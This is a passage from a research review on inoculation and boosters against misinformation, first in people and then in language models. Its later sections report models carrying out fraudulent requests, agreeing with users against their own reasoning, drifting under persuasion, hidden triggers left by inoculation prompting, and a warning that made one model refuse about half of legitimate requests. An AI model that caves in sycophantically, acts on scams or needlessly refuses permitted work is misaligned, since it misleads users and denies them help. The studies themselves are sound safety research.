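As the table shows, watching the same video again improved recall at least as much as the memory video did, but it barely improved discernment. This is hard to explain if boosters work by restoring memory.

The repeated video clearly strengthened memory, but its gain of 0.02 was no better than the threat video's 0.03. Maertens and colleagues regard the threat video's failure as further evidence that memory, rather than motivation, matters most. By the same reasoning, the repeated video's result ought to count against memory, at least as the 12-question test measures it.

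Luck may explain part of the memory video's lead over the repeated video, which is 0.19, with *p* around .005 before correction and close to .05 after it. When researchers test several boosters, the measured lead of the best one is usually somewhat exaggerated, because a booster is more likely to come first if chance has also raised its score. Maertens and colleagues could check for some of this luck by comparing the inoculated groups' scores on the first test. These groups had all received identical treatment by then, so any difference between them existed before the booster. The published comparison uses only the scores from day 29 and does not adjust for such differences.

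The recall test may also have favoured people who watched the original video twice, because it covered details they had a second chance to learn, such as which headline the video used as an example. The memory video had similar but not identical content, and its viewers may have better understood the general idea, which is what they needed to judge new posts. People who recognised the old video may have watched it less attentively.

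Older work gives some support to the idea that fresh material lasts longer. *The conundrum of the timing of counterarguing effects in resistance* (Pfau, Compton and colleagues, 2006) compared inoculation messages that refuted the same arguments as a later attack with messages that refuted different ones. The "same" messages were better at first at prompting counterarguments, but their effect faded, and the "different" messages were better at sustaining counterarguing. However, the study compared first inoculations, not boosters.

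The warning and emotional music in the original video may also have made it less effective the second time. The memory video was both new and free of warnings, so we can't tell from this study which difference mattered. An experiment with four groups could separate them by showing people either the old video or the new one, each with or without a warning. Until someone runs that experiment, the practical advice is to explain the technique again in a new way rather than count on a repeat of the old video to do much.

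### Quizzes

A quiz is easy to give, and it requires people to use the lesson instead of just hearing it again. The main evidence for using quizzes as boosters comes from earlier studies in which tests accidentally prolonged protection. Capewell and colleagues argue that lasting effects require active rehearsal. That is probably too strong, since people who read the petition text took no test until the end and still showed a small effect after a month.

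Quizzes seem to work better when people learn whether they were right. In the first experiment by Leder and colleagues, 191 people played *Bad News* and then rated a set of posts. Half of them also named the manipulation technique in each post and got feedback on their answers. A week later, this half rated misinformation 0.56 standard deviations lower and real news 1.03 standard deviations higher than the players who had rated the same posts without feedback. Both groups had taken the test straight after the game, so the testing effect alone can't explain the difference.

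The improvement on real news is especially welcome because critics of these games worry that players learn to distrust everything. However, the feedback praised people only for choosing the ends of the scale. Someone who already leaned the right way could have learned to answer "very unreliable" instead of "somewhat unreliable", which would have raised their score without improving their judgement. Leder and colleagues addressed this in a second experiment with more than 300 people in the United Kingdom. One group was told only whether each rating fell on the correct side of neutral, and feedback still helped a week later.

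Both experiments gave the quiz immediately after the game, so they support building a quiz into the inoculation. They don't show whether a quiz can restore protection that has already faded. People who have forgotten most of the lesson will get many answers wrong and will depend on the feedback to relearn it.

### Talking about it

Conversation is the only booster that might happen without prompting, but most people apparently don't talk much about the topic. In the first of the video studies by Maertens and colleagues, participants averaged 2.37 on a 1-to-7 scale of how much they had talked about emotional language on social media in the previous two weeks. A researcher who wants to use conversation as a booster will probably have to ask participants to talk.

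Krishna and Christakis (2025), in *Countering the Forgetting of Novel Health Information with 'Social Boosting'*, looked at what happens when people have more opportunities to talk, using data from a trial in rural Honduras. Trained counsellors visited households every month for 22 months to teach them about the health of mothers and babies. Among the 3,910 people counselled, those with more friends were more likely to answer correctly in the final survey, which began about four months after the visits ended.

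One question was a riddle about caring for a newborn's umbilical cord. It was new to the villagers, so they couldn't have known the answer beforehand. Each additional friend was associated with a 27.8% increase in what the paper calls the likelihood of answering correctly. The figure comes from a logistic regression, which normally gives changes in odds, so someone with a 50% chance of answering correctly would have about a 56% chance with one more friend.

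Krishna and Christakis call this "social boosting", but nobody assigned friends at random, and sociable people may pay more attention to visitors or have better memories. They adjusted for age, education, the number of visits and several other differences, which only partly solves this problem. They also counted friends but did not measure conversations. Because they surveyed people only once after the programme, they can't tell whether friends slowed forgetting or passed on the answer to people who had never learned it.

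Health facts are also easier to pass on than the skill of spotting manipulation. To test directly whether explaining the lesson helps people resist manipulation, researchers could ask a random half of inoculated people to explain it to a friend, then compare the two halves a month later. They should also test the friends, since a garbled explanation could spread as easily as a good one.

### Attacks and repeated boosters

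The argument for using attacks as boosters rests on McGuire's idea that people need practice defending their beliefs. The risk is that the attack persuades them. In *One Dose Is Not Enough* (2023), a study of how younger and older adults rated statements containing COVID-19 misinformation, corrective information helped less when misinformation followed it. The study tested corrections, not inoculations, but it shows that later falsehoods can weaken a lesson instead of reinforcing it.

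Ivanov, Parker and Dillingham tested both kinds of booster in a 2018 experiment with 230 people. After the first inoculation, some participants received a second inoculation message and others an attack message. Participants then faced an attack two, four or six weeks after the first inoculation, and those who waited longer resisted it less. The researchers concluded that repeating the inoculation message could make the effect last longer, but did not say the same of attack messages.

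Their comparisons with people who had no booster were small. The effect sizes below follow from the averages and standard deviations they report.

| | People with boosters | People without | Advantage (*d*) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One repeated message | 31 | 29 | 0.11 | .67 |
| Two repeated messages | 26 | 32 | 0.86 | < .01 |

Attitudes averaged 0.14 after one booster and 0.71 after two, a modest difference, while the corresponding unboosted groups averaged −0.17 and −1.57. Most of the second booster's apparent benefit therefore comes from how badly the unboosted group did in that comparison, presumably because they had waited longer. The interval around 0.86 is also wide, from about 0.3 to 1.4. The experiment is the best evidence that repeated boosters can restore resistance, but it is weak evidence about how many boosters people need.

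Resistance also held up when participants faced three attacks in a row, with no significant change in attitudes from one attack to the next. This test seems to have involved only about 30 people, so it is weak evidence that inoculated people can withstand repeated attacks.

Pfau and colleagues also tried boosters, given five to 21 days after inoculation, and found that they kept people producing counterarguments for up to 44 days. Krishna and Christakis write that studies with booster messages have shown effectiveness up to at least 44 days. If they are referring to the same result, they overstate it, because someone can think of counterarguments and still change their mind.

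### When to give it

The strongest reason to wait before giving a booster comes from research on spaced practice, which means spreading learning over several sessions. A month later, people usually remember more from two ten-minute sessions a week apart than from one twenty-minute session. One explanation is that recalling something half-forgotten takes effort, and that effort strengthens the memory. If the gap is too long, people have nothing left to recall and have to start again.

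How long to wait before a booster depends on how long the memory has to last. In 2008, Nicholas Cepeda and colleagues reported an experiment in which more than 1,350 people learned obscure facts, reviewed them after a gap and then took a final test. When the test came a week after the review, the best gap was 20% to 40% of that week. When the test came a year later, the best gap was only 5% to 10% of the year, but that is still about two and a half to five weeks.

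By that standard, a booster after eight or nine days was a sensible choice for a test three weeks later, and a campaign meant to protect people for most of a year should leave a longer gap. But people can encounter manipulation while they wait for the booster, so the best gap for memory could leave them poorly protected for several weeks.

It also matters whether a booster only restores the original protection or also slows later forgetting. In the text study, boosted readers took their test about 21 days after the second reading and showed an effect of 0.475. If that reading had only restored the original protection, the effect should have been about the same as 21 days after a single reading. Nobody measured that effect, but the power curve fitted earlier and the exponential that loses 4% a day both give about 0.29. The difference suggests that the second reading either slowed forgetting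 or raised protection above its original level. However, the interval around 0.475 starts at 0.287, so it is still just possible that the booster only restored the original protection.

An agency's costs depend heavily on whether a booster only restarts the decline or also slows it. Suppose the agency wants to keep the text's effect above 0.40. On the power curve, the effect falls to that level in about a week, so if each booster only restarts the decline, the agency needs one a week, or 26 in half a year. Suppose instead that the second reading brings the effect back to 0.739 and slows the decline just enough to produce the measured 0.475, which requires lowering the exponent *b* from 0.30 to 0.14. The effect would then stay above 0.40 for about ten weeks. Both figures extrapolate heavily from a few uncertain measurements, but the difference between them shows why the question deserves an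 experiment.

Maertens and colleagues suspect that the forgetting curve flattens after enough boosters, as it often does with other kinds of learning, and they call for studies of repeated boosters. They gave all their boosters after about eight or nine days, so their results can't show whether day three or day 30 would have been better.

For now, the timing of a booster has to depend on when manipulation is expected. If it is expected at a known time, such as the last week before a vote, a booster a few days beforehand makes sense, even if that isn't ideal for long-term memory. If it could come at any time, a reasonable guess is to give one booster early, when protection fades fastest, and then others at growing intervals to take advantage of spacing.

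### A schedule that could show restoration

A study of boosters should start with an inoculation that works well at first and then fades, or there will be little to restore. The short video is a poor candidate because its effect was small to begin with. *Bad News* is better because its effect starts out large and shrinks quickly.

The booster could be a new five-minute explanation of the techniques followed by a quiz with feedback. This combines the features of the memory video and of the feedback exercises, which have the best evidence behind them. The researchers would randomly assign people to one of four groups:

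| Group | Day 0 | Day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Uninoculated | Tetris | Unrelated quiz |
| Single dose | *Bad News* | Unrelated quiz |
| Boosted | *Bad News* | Booster |
| Booster only | Tetris | Booster |

Everyone who will take a later test has a task on day 10, so people in each group have similar reasons to drop out. The studies by Maertens and colleagues had no group that received only the booster, so researchers can't tell from them whether boosted people do well because they had two lessons or because they had one recently.

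Each person takes the test once. Some people from the uninoculated and single-dose groups take it on day 0, immediately after playing. Others, from all four groups, take it on day 30 or day 90. The test contains equal numbers of manipulative and sound posts, none of which appeared in the game or the quiz.

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Single-dose effect on day 0 and on day 30, each against uninoculated people | Protection faded, so there was something to restore |
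| Boosted and single-dose groups on day 30 | The booster restored or preserved protection |
| Boosted and booster-only groups on day 30 | The original game was still contributing |
| Boosted and single-dose groups on day 90 | The booster's benefit lasted |

The most important comparison is between boosted and single-dose people on day 30. The researchers should name it as their main test before they collect any data, so that they don't have to correct its *p*-value for the other comparisons. In the text study, that correction raised *p* from about .03 to .085.

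Suppose the effect is 0.78 straight after the game. By day 30, it is 0.25 in people who only played the game and 0.50 in people who also had the booster. The booster has restored 0.25 of the 0.53 lost, or 47%. If people who had only the booster are at 0.30, the two lessons together achieve more than either alone, and giving both is worthwhile. If they are also at 0.50, the agency could drop the game and give only the later lesson.

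To have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.20 for boosted people, the study needs about 390 people in each of its ten groups, or 3,900 in total. If 48% drop out by day 30, as in the text study, and 60% by day 90, the researchers would have to recruit about 7,700.

The same design can test timing if some people get the booster on day 3 and others on day 30. Testing everyone on day 90 shows which booster date protects people better on that day, which is what a campaign with a fixed deadline needs to know. To isolate the effect of spacing, researchers would have to test everyone the same number of days after the booster, because by day 90 the people boosted on day 30 have had less time to forget it.

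## Inoculating a language model and measuring the first effect

A booster for a language model makes sense only if the first inoculation worked, because if the warning hardly changes what the model does, there is no effect for a booster to restore.

Researchers have tried to inoculate models either by putting a warning or a lesson about manipulation into the context or by fine-tuning them on false claims labelled as false. Only fine-tuning carries over into new conversations by itself.

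### A lesson in the context

The largest improvement in a model's judgement comes from a briefing on persuasion strategies. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, used AI to label the strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages. They sorted the strategies into 13 groups, such as appeals to authority and appeals to fear. Their briefing explains how common each group is and which ones tend to appear together, and includes a reminder that a persuasion strategy does not by itself make a claim false.

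They gave the briefing to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and had it answer as one of 50 simulated American adults. It rated the believability of 240 false and 40 true claims from 1 to 7, all about events after its training data ended. The model rated true claims 0.77 points higher than false ones without a briefing and 2.06 points higher with it. Ratings of true claims rose from 4.03 to 4.69 and ratings of false claims fell from 3.25 to 2.63, so the model had not simply become more suspicious.

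The gap nearly tripled partly because the model used more of the scale, so it overstates the improvement. The area under the curve, which depends only on how the model ranks the claims, rose from 0.68 to 0.81, a clear but less dramatic gain.

For another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the briefing widened the gap only when it included the reminder. On false claims about which the model reported no factual knowledge, the gap was 0.88 without a briefing, 1.96 with the full briefing, and 0.44 when the researchers left out the reminder. The briefing without the reminder made the model trust true claims less but didn't reduce its trust in false ones, which is what critics of *Bad News* feared would happen to players.

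It is hard to tell exactly what the models learned. GPT-4o wrote all the false claims, while the researchers compiled the true ones from news outlets and official sources. The briefing may therefore have partly helped the models recognise AI-written text. The models also had to name the strategies in each claim before rating it, but only when the briefing covered strategies. Some of the gain may come from that extra analysis.

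The same briefing helped people much less. In a study of 749 US adults, Guo and colleagues gave some participants the briefing and three practice claims, and found no significant average gain over no briefing (0.23 points, *d* = 0.15, *p* = .39). The estimated gain was larger for unfamiliar topics, at 0.42 points. Since the first effect differs this much between people and models, there is little reason to expect it to fade at the same rate in both.

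Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2026), in *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection*, had five language models write their own inoculation material. Each model first analysed a text for five kinds of malicious intent, such as undermining trust in public institutions. It then received its analysis, along with a warning that the text might hide such intent, and decided whether the text was disinformation. On English texts, the average F1 score rose from 0.716 to 0.778. F1 combines the share of disinformation a model catches with the share of its flagged texts that are disinformation. Because each model analysed the same text it was about to judge, the method is closer to thinking before answering than to preparing for a later attack.

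### Judging a notice and acting on it

More and more models can send payments and submit forms, and a model that correctly calls a message suspicious can still do what the message asks. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both whether models judged messages to be suspicious and whether they acted on them. They used AI models to generate 196 false notices and paired each with a legitimate one from the same fictional organisation. In an example from their training data, a university announces that it is closing for two weeks and that students must reapply for financial aid by 5 p.m. that day. The user then asks the model to submit the form.

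In the main experiment, each of five models rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7, then received the user's request and a set of simulated tools. An action counted as harmful only if the model made a complete tool call containing the harmful content.

In some trials, the model read a 44-word forewarning before the notice. The warning explained that fraudsters often use urgent deadlines, account checks and fees, and told the model to verify such claims through an independent official channel. In other trials, the model read one of two prebunks, which added a misleading example and a refutation. The example in one prebunk was written like a news report, and the example in the other was an instruction to the reader, like the notices. Control trials began with an unrelated message.

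| | Harmful: unrelated message | Harmful: forewarning | Harmful: prebunk, report | Harmful: prebunk, instruction | Legitimate: no message | Legitimate: forewarning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 53% | 62% | 63% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 87% | 79% | 81% | 82% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 97% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 73% | 52% | 56% | 57% | 99% | 92% |
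| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29% | 7% | 16% | 11% | 89% | 48% |

The forewarning significantly reduced harmful actions, by 8 to 21 percentage points, in four of the five models. Qwen3-14B carried out almost every false notice regardless of what it had read. Neither prebunk did better than the forewarning in any model, and both did significantly worse in Llama.

This is surprising under McGuire's theory, in which the refutation supplies the material for a defence. Perhaps a model trained on a great deal of text about fraud needs only a cue to apply what it learned. Examples did help one model in an earlier, smaller study by Kanaan and colleagues, which used 20 notices they wrote themselves. In Gemma-2-27B, a short worked example cut harmful actions to 23%, compared with 44% for the forewarning. In Gemma-2-9B there was no real difference, and in Llama the worked example did worse, at 32% against 20%.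 Anyone inoculating a particular model would therefore have to test both the forewarning and the worked example on it.

### Protection or reluctance

The forewarning reduced Gemini's harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but it also reduced legitimate ones from 89% to 48%. Gemini then refused about half of its user's legitimate requests, which would make it of little use as an assistant.

Signal detection theory can show whether the model became more selective or just more reluctant to act. If a legitimate action counts as a hit and a harmful one as a false alarm, Gemini's *d*′ went from 1.78 without a message to 1.43 with the forewarning. For Llama, it went from 1.08 to 0.70. These are rough calculations from the published rates, and both drops could be noise, but there is no sign that either model's actions became more selective. (The Gemma and Qwen models carried out nearly all legitimate requests,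 and *d*′ is unreliable when a rate is so close to 100%.)

The tradeoff could still be worthwhile. With the forewarning, Gemini carried out about seven legitimate requests for every harmful one, compared with about three without it. A bank might accept many needless refusals to prevent one fraudulent payment, but someone using an assistant to manage a calendar probably would not.

All three messages helped all five models give legitimate notices higher credibility ratings than false ones, including Qwen3-14B, whose actions barely changed. A researcher who collected only ratings would have concluded that the inoculation worked in every model.

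Even without a warning, the models often acted against their own credibility ratings. They carried out between 27% and 99% of the false notices they had rated 3 or lower. Gemini refused every request involving credentials or payments but carried out 48% of the requests about schedules, locations and procedures, even though it rated their credibility at 1.70 on average.

Some of this happens because the model obeys the user. In a follow-up, the user forwarded the message with the necessary details and asked the model to handle it as it judged best. Harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level, but legitimate ones fell by a similar proportion. By contrast, when Kanaan and colleagues added spelling mistakes and other signs of a scam, credibility fell by almost a full point, but harmful actions fell by only 4.8 percentage points. Making a model more suspicious may therefore do little unless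 it also learns to stop when it is suspicious.

The harmful-action rates somewhat overstate the models' gullibility. A model often can't check whether an event has moved to another building, and a human assistant would probably update the calendar too. Four of the five models are also fairly small and old, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

### When the rating question protects the model

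Models took harmful actions more often when Kanaan and colleagues did not first ask them to rate a notice. The share of harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average. In Llama it rose from 75% to 98%, and in Gemini from 29% to 48%. The increase was 27 points for requests involving credentials or payments and 7 points for other requests.

The forewarning also reduced harmful actions by about 15 points on average, compared with the unrelated message. So the rating question, which was meant only to measure the models' judgement, protected them about as well as the warning did. The main experiment always paired the forewarning with the rating question, so it can't show how much the warning would help in ordinary use, when nobody asks the model for a rating.

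The result resembles the testing effect in people, but it can't come from a strengthened memory, because answering a question doesn't change a model's weights. The answer does stay in the context, where it can influence the next reply. When the researchers reminded models of their earlier rating just before the request, harmful actions fell by a further 16 points.

Researchers can avoid this problem more easily in models than in people, because they don't need a separate group for each delay. They can restart the conversation from the same text and leave out the earlier question. If nothing carries over between runs, an early test cannot affect a later one. They need to do this each time they measure resistance, because repeating a rating question throughout a conversation would act like a series of boosters.

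### Training on labelled falsehoods

Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, proposed "model immunization", which means fine-tuning a model on ordinary data mixed with a small share of false claims, each labelled as false and paired with a correction. In their experiments, 5% of the examples were fact-checked falsehoods about politics, health and science (1,611 in total), and the rest were correct answers to ordinary questions.

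Across four models, the share of new false claims that the models rejected rose from 45.8% to 76.0%. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 40.1% to 52.5%. Raza and colleagues also varied the dose in one model, Mistral-7B:

| Share of falsehoods in the training data | False claims rejected | General knowledge test (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.5% | 58.4 |
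| 2% | 64.5% | 58.2 |
| 5% | 79.0% | 57.9 |
| 10% | 83.5% | 57.1 |
| 20% | 85.0% | 55.2 |

They recommend 5% to 10%, because larger doses add little resistance and cost more general knowledge.

The protection seems to extend beyond the topics in the training data, though less strongly. A model trained only on health falsehoods rejected 84.2% of new health falsehoods, 68.5% of scientific ones and 61.8% of political ones. But Raza and colleagues do not report how often this model rejected each kind before training, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from training.

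The experiments have two other gaps. The rejection test contained only false claims, so a model that rejected everything would have got a perfect score. Raza and colleagues acknowledge the risk of excessive refusal but did not measure it. They also compared the immunized models only with the original ones, not with models fine-tuned on the ordinary data alone.

Kanaan and colleagues filled both gaps in their own fine-tuning experiment, and filling the second mattered a great deal. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 249 false notices, each paired with a refusal, and 249 legitimate ones, each paired with the requested action. Control models received the same amount of training on legitimate notices only. The test used 204 real attacks, taken from fact-checking archives and fraudulent text messages, and 203 legitimate requests.

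| | Harmful: original model | Harmful: control training | Harmful: defensive training | Legitimate: original model | Legitimate: defensive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rating first | 78% | 97% | 27% | 98% | 97% |
| Llama, no rating | 92% | 98% | 71% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemma, rating first | 87% | 99% | 16% | 98% | 84% |
| Gemma, no rating | 94% | 99% | 44% | 98% | 99% |

Control training made the models more willing to do harm, presumably because they had practised carrying out requests. Defensive training therefore looks more protective when compared with the control model than with the original. With the rating question, it reduced Llama's harmful actions by 70 percentage points compared with the control model and by 50 points compared with the original. The control comparison isolates the effect of the false notices. The comparison with the original is the relevant one for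 a developer deciding whether to apply the whole procedure to an existing model.

Training also made the models more selective, which the forewarning apparently did not do. With the rating question, *d*′ rose from about 1.2 to 2.4 in Llama and from 0.8 to 2.0 in Gemma. The false notices in training were AI-generated and the attacks in the test were real, so the models did not merely memorise the examples. But the training notices and the test attacks used the same four tools, and the researchers did not check whether the training had damaged other abilities.

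Without the rating question, the effect was much weaker and, in Llama, unreliable. Kanaan and colleagues trained each model three times, and Llama's results varied so much between runs that the 95% interval for its advantage over the control included zero. With the rating question, adding a prebunk to the trained models cut harmful actions further, to 13% in Llama and 7% in Gemma. But legitimate actions also fell, to 76% and 72%, so the researchers advise against combining the training with a prebunk.

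Models may also gain some resistance from published fact-checks that end up in their training data. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* examined four models' responses to 63 fabrications from known influence operations. The models rejected 93% of those that a certified fact-checking organisation had debunked and 76% of the others. Their responses sometimes used the vocabulary of the published corrections, which suggests that the models had learned from the fact-checks. But the fact-checked claims were not chosen at random. Fact-checkers may choose claims that are more prominent or easier to disprove, and models might reject such claims more often even without a fact-check.

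### A different method with the same name

Inoculation prompting is a way to stop a model from picking up bad habits during training, not a warning placed in a prompt. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a model trained on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. To teach the model the capitals but not the Spanish, developers add the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and remove it after training. The finished model answers in English, often in capitals.

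Tan and colleagues think this works because the instruction makes the Spanish answers less surprising to the model, so training puts less pressure on it to change how it behaves in general.

In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to more practical problems. One was sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They trained a small model on maths conversations in which the user was always right, which would normally teach it to agree with everyone. When they added an instruction to behave as if the user's solution was correct, the model picked up less of this habit. Changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective.

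Despite its name, the method doesn't use the warnings, refutations or weakened attacks of psychological inoculation. It protects a model from its own training data, whereas psychological inoculation protects people from messages they meet later. A model that has avoided learning sycophancy may resist a pushy user better, but researchers would have to test that separately.

An inoculated model can also still show the unwanted trait when prompted. Tan and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, which can make a model behave badly in many other ways. Inoculation prompting prevented most of this wider misbehaviour, but an ordinary instruction such as "You write insecure code" could still bring it out. Two later papers describe methods meant to reduce such hidden triggers. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) uses the inoculation instruction only on examples that show the unwanted trait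 and gives clean examples other instructions, some of which directly negate it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the instruction with a removable set of weights that produces the trait during training.

Kyrychenko and van der Linden, whose research on people appears throughout the literature on boosters, connected the two meanings of inoculation in a 2026 commentary in *The Lancet Digital Health*. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, they suggest fine-tuning a model on false health claims while instructing it to produce misinformation. When later instructed to be helpful, the model should be more likely to answer truthfully or push back on false claims.

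This is only a proposal. The first half is plausible because studies of inoculation prompting show that a model can learn from bad examples without imitating them elsewhere. The second half is more speculative, because a model that doesn't invent medical falsehoods could still accept one from a user or a hospital note. Raza and colleagues' method addresses that problem more directly by training the model to reject false claims and correct them.

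### Whether anyone tested again later

None of these studies can show how long a model's resistance lasts.

| | Where the inoculation is | When the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Context | At once, with a separate run for each claim |
| Modzelewski and colleagues | Context | At once, in the next step |
| Kanaan and colleagues, messages | Context | Within the same short conversation |
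| Kanaan and colleagues, training | Weights | After training, with no further training |
| Raza and colleagues | Weights | After training, with no further training |
| Tan and colleagues, Wichers and colleagues | Weights (inoculation prompting) | After training, with the instruction removed |

The audit of fact-checks also lacks a before-and-after comparison, because its researchers did not control what the models had read or when. Tan and colleagues trained one model in two stages, but the inoculation came in the second, so no further training followed that could have weakened it.

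Kanaan and colleagues come closest to testing whether a warning still works in a later turn. Their model reads the warning, rates the notice and only then receives the request, so the warning's effect survives one intervening exchange. Many real conversations are far longer, and a user may keep pushing after the first refusal. Raza and colleagues suggest regular "boosters" for models, by which they mean training on newly emerged falsehoods. This would extend the protection to new claims. They leave open whether a model also needs boosters to restore lost protection.

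The first effects also differ in how useful they would be for studying how inoculation fades. The forewarning changed Qwen3-14B's rate of harmful actions by only 2 percentage points, so there would be almost no effect to track. Defensive training gave Gemma-2-9B a 55-point advantage over its control even without the rating question, and the model still carried out 99% of legitimate requests. That advantage could shrink by half and still be easy to detect.

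## Keeping a model's resistance through a long conversation

A model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, so only the growing context can weaken a warning given at the start. With every message, the warning becomes a smaller part of the context.

### What takes the place of time

The closest human counterpart is interference from other memories. A person may no longer be able to recall the lesson, though, while a model still has the warning word for word unless the application has cut or summarised the start of the conversation to save space. A warning in the deleted part is then lost completely, which rarely happens in people.

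An early study suggested why a warning might lose influence while it is still in the context. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different instructions, such as always replying in French. Within eight rounds, Llama 2 followed its own instruction less and less and began to adopt its partner's.

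Li and colleagues linked this decline to attention, the weights a model gives to each earlier piece of text when it produces the next one. The weights add up to 1, so weight given to new text leaves less for old text. In a smaller Llama 2 model, the share going to the original instruction stayed roughly level during each reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If length alone were responsible, the share would have fallen steadily. They called this a hypothesis about the cause, since they had shown only that the two declines occur together. The models are also very old by now.

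More recent evidence suggests that a model can give up a position without forgetting it. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined the written reasoning that some models produce before they reply. When models gave in to a user, their reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. One model agreed even though its reasoning had identified agreeing as a lie.

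### Debating, reading and doing research

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model's views change as its context fills up. They asked each model a question, gave it something to do, and then asked the question again. They also measured behaviour, such as which tool the model used for a task when each choice implied a stance.

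In two of the four settings, another model tried to change the tested model's mind, either in a debate where each defended a side or through ten rounds of persuasion. The questions came from 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries, meaning requests that one model had accepted and another had refused. In the other two settings, the model had no opponent. It read up to 80,000 words of political writing, or searched the web for material, and then answered survey questions on issues such as gun control.

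The table shows the share of stated beliefs that changed, and then the share of behaviours that changed. The persuasion figures are for arguments based on information.

| | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55% / 41% | 73% / 43% | 14% / 10% | 2% / 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% / 40% | 27% / 38% | 18% / 18% | 11% / 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44% / 24% | 38% / 25% | 12% / 9% | 10% / 8% |
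| GPT-OSS-120B | 24% / 18% | 24% / 19% | 7% / 16% | 5% / 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13% / 26% | 10% / 24% |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27% / 23% | 11% / 25% |

GPT-5 changed its stated view in more than half of the debates, but this figure doesn't measure how often it gave in to pressure. The dilemmas have no agreed answer, and on the safety queries a change could be an improvement. Geng and colleagues note that Claude often refused these queries, which made its partner more likely to see them as harmful. They compared each model's answer with its own earlier one, not with a control conversation of the same length, so some of the changes may have happened without a debate.

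Stated beliefs and behaviour also changed at different speeds. In persuasion, models' stated beliefs changed mostly in the first few rounds, while their behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. A researcher who tracked only stated beliefs could conclude that a model had stabilised when its behaviour was still changing.

The reading experiments point to another difference from human interference, which is usually strongest between similar memories. Geng and colleagues removed the 200 sentences most relevant to the survey topics from a set of conservative texts. Grok 4 shifted in 90% of cases with or without those sentences. DeepSeek V3.1 shifted in 17% with the full text and 7% without them, though these figures seem to rest on only 30 cases each. For Grok 4 at least, the text's general slant apparently mattered more than what it said about the survey topics.

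### Pressure that doesn't let up

Tang and colleagues provide the best measurements of how resistance changes with the number of turns. They had a model play a user who is confidently wrong and never backs down. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights use weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, held its position at full strength through turn 9 and gave in at turn 12. The table shows how many models had endorsed the false claim by each turn, across 100 such questions. It also shows how many had endorsed a stereotype by turn 25 in a second set of 100.

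| | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 15 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 | Stereotypes, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 53% | 58% | 65% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 70% | 72% | 74% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 85% | 90% | 92% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 96% | 97% | 97% | 62% |

These figures include the 2% to 8% of factual questions that the models did not answer correctly at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also played the user and judged the replies, so its own result deserves some caution, but a human checker agreed with 88% of its verdicts.

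A test that stopped at turn five would have missed most of GPT-5.6 Terra's failures. The model was most likely to give in early on. Of the conversations in which it had not given in after five turns, it gave in during the next five in 27%. For each later block of five turns, the rate was 11% to 17% of the remaining conversations. This resembles the early loss in people who read the climate petition text. But the falling rate may not mean the model became more resistant, because the questions it was least sure about had probably dropped out first.

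Models resisted stereotypes better than false facts. Tang and colleagues suspect this is because developers explicitly train models not to endorse stereotypes, but don't similarly train them to stick to a correct fact when a user keeps disagreeing. If they are right, that favours training an inoculation into a model's weights.

Emotional appeals weakened a model's position in 44% of the turns that used them, compared with 20% for appeals to logic. But the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have used emotional appeals when a model was already wavering.

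Some models can be persuaded to abandon even very basic facts. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) got some models to accept that Barcelona is the capital of Spain by first establishing that the model and user were friends and that friends trust each other. Newer models resisted for longer. The researchers were looking for any line of conversation that worked, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

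On moral questions, models move proportionally less towards a view that is further from their own. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, asked eight models to judge 78 dilemmas on a seven-point scale and then argued for a different point on it. When the new view was one or two points away, models moved 30% to 50% of the way towards it. When it was four or more points away, they moved only 7% to 24% of the way. A persuader might therefore get further with a series of small steps than with one big one, although the study did not test this. Models were also generally more influenced by a view presented as their own previous answer, which is what each small concession becomes in a long conversation.

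### Drifting out of character

A model can also change more generally, by moving away from its normal character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the average activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text) of three open models playing hundreds of characters, from consultant to ghost. They compared these with the average activations of the model's normal helpful persona. The difference gives a direction they call the Assistant Axis, and a model's position along it shows how close it is to its normal character.

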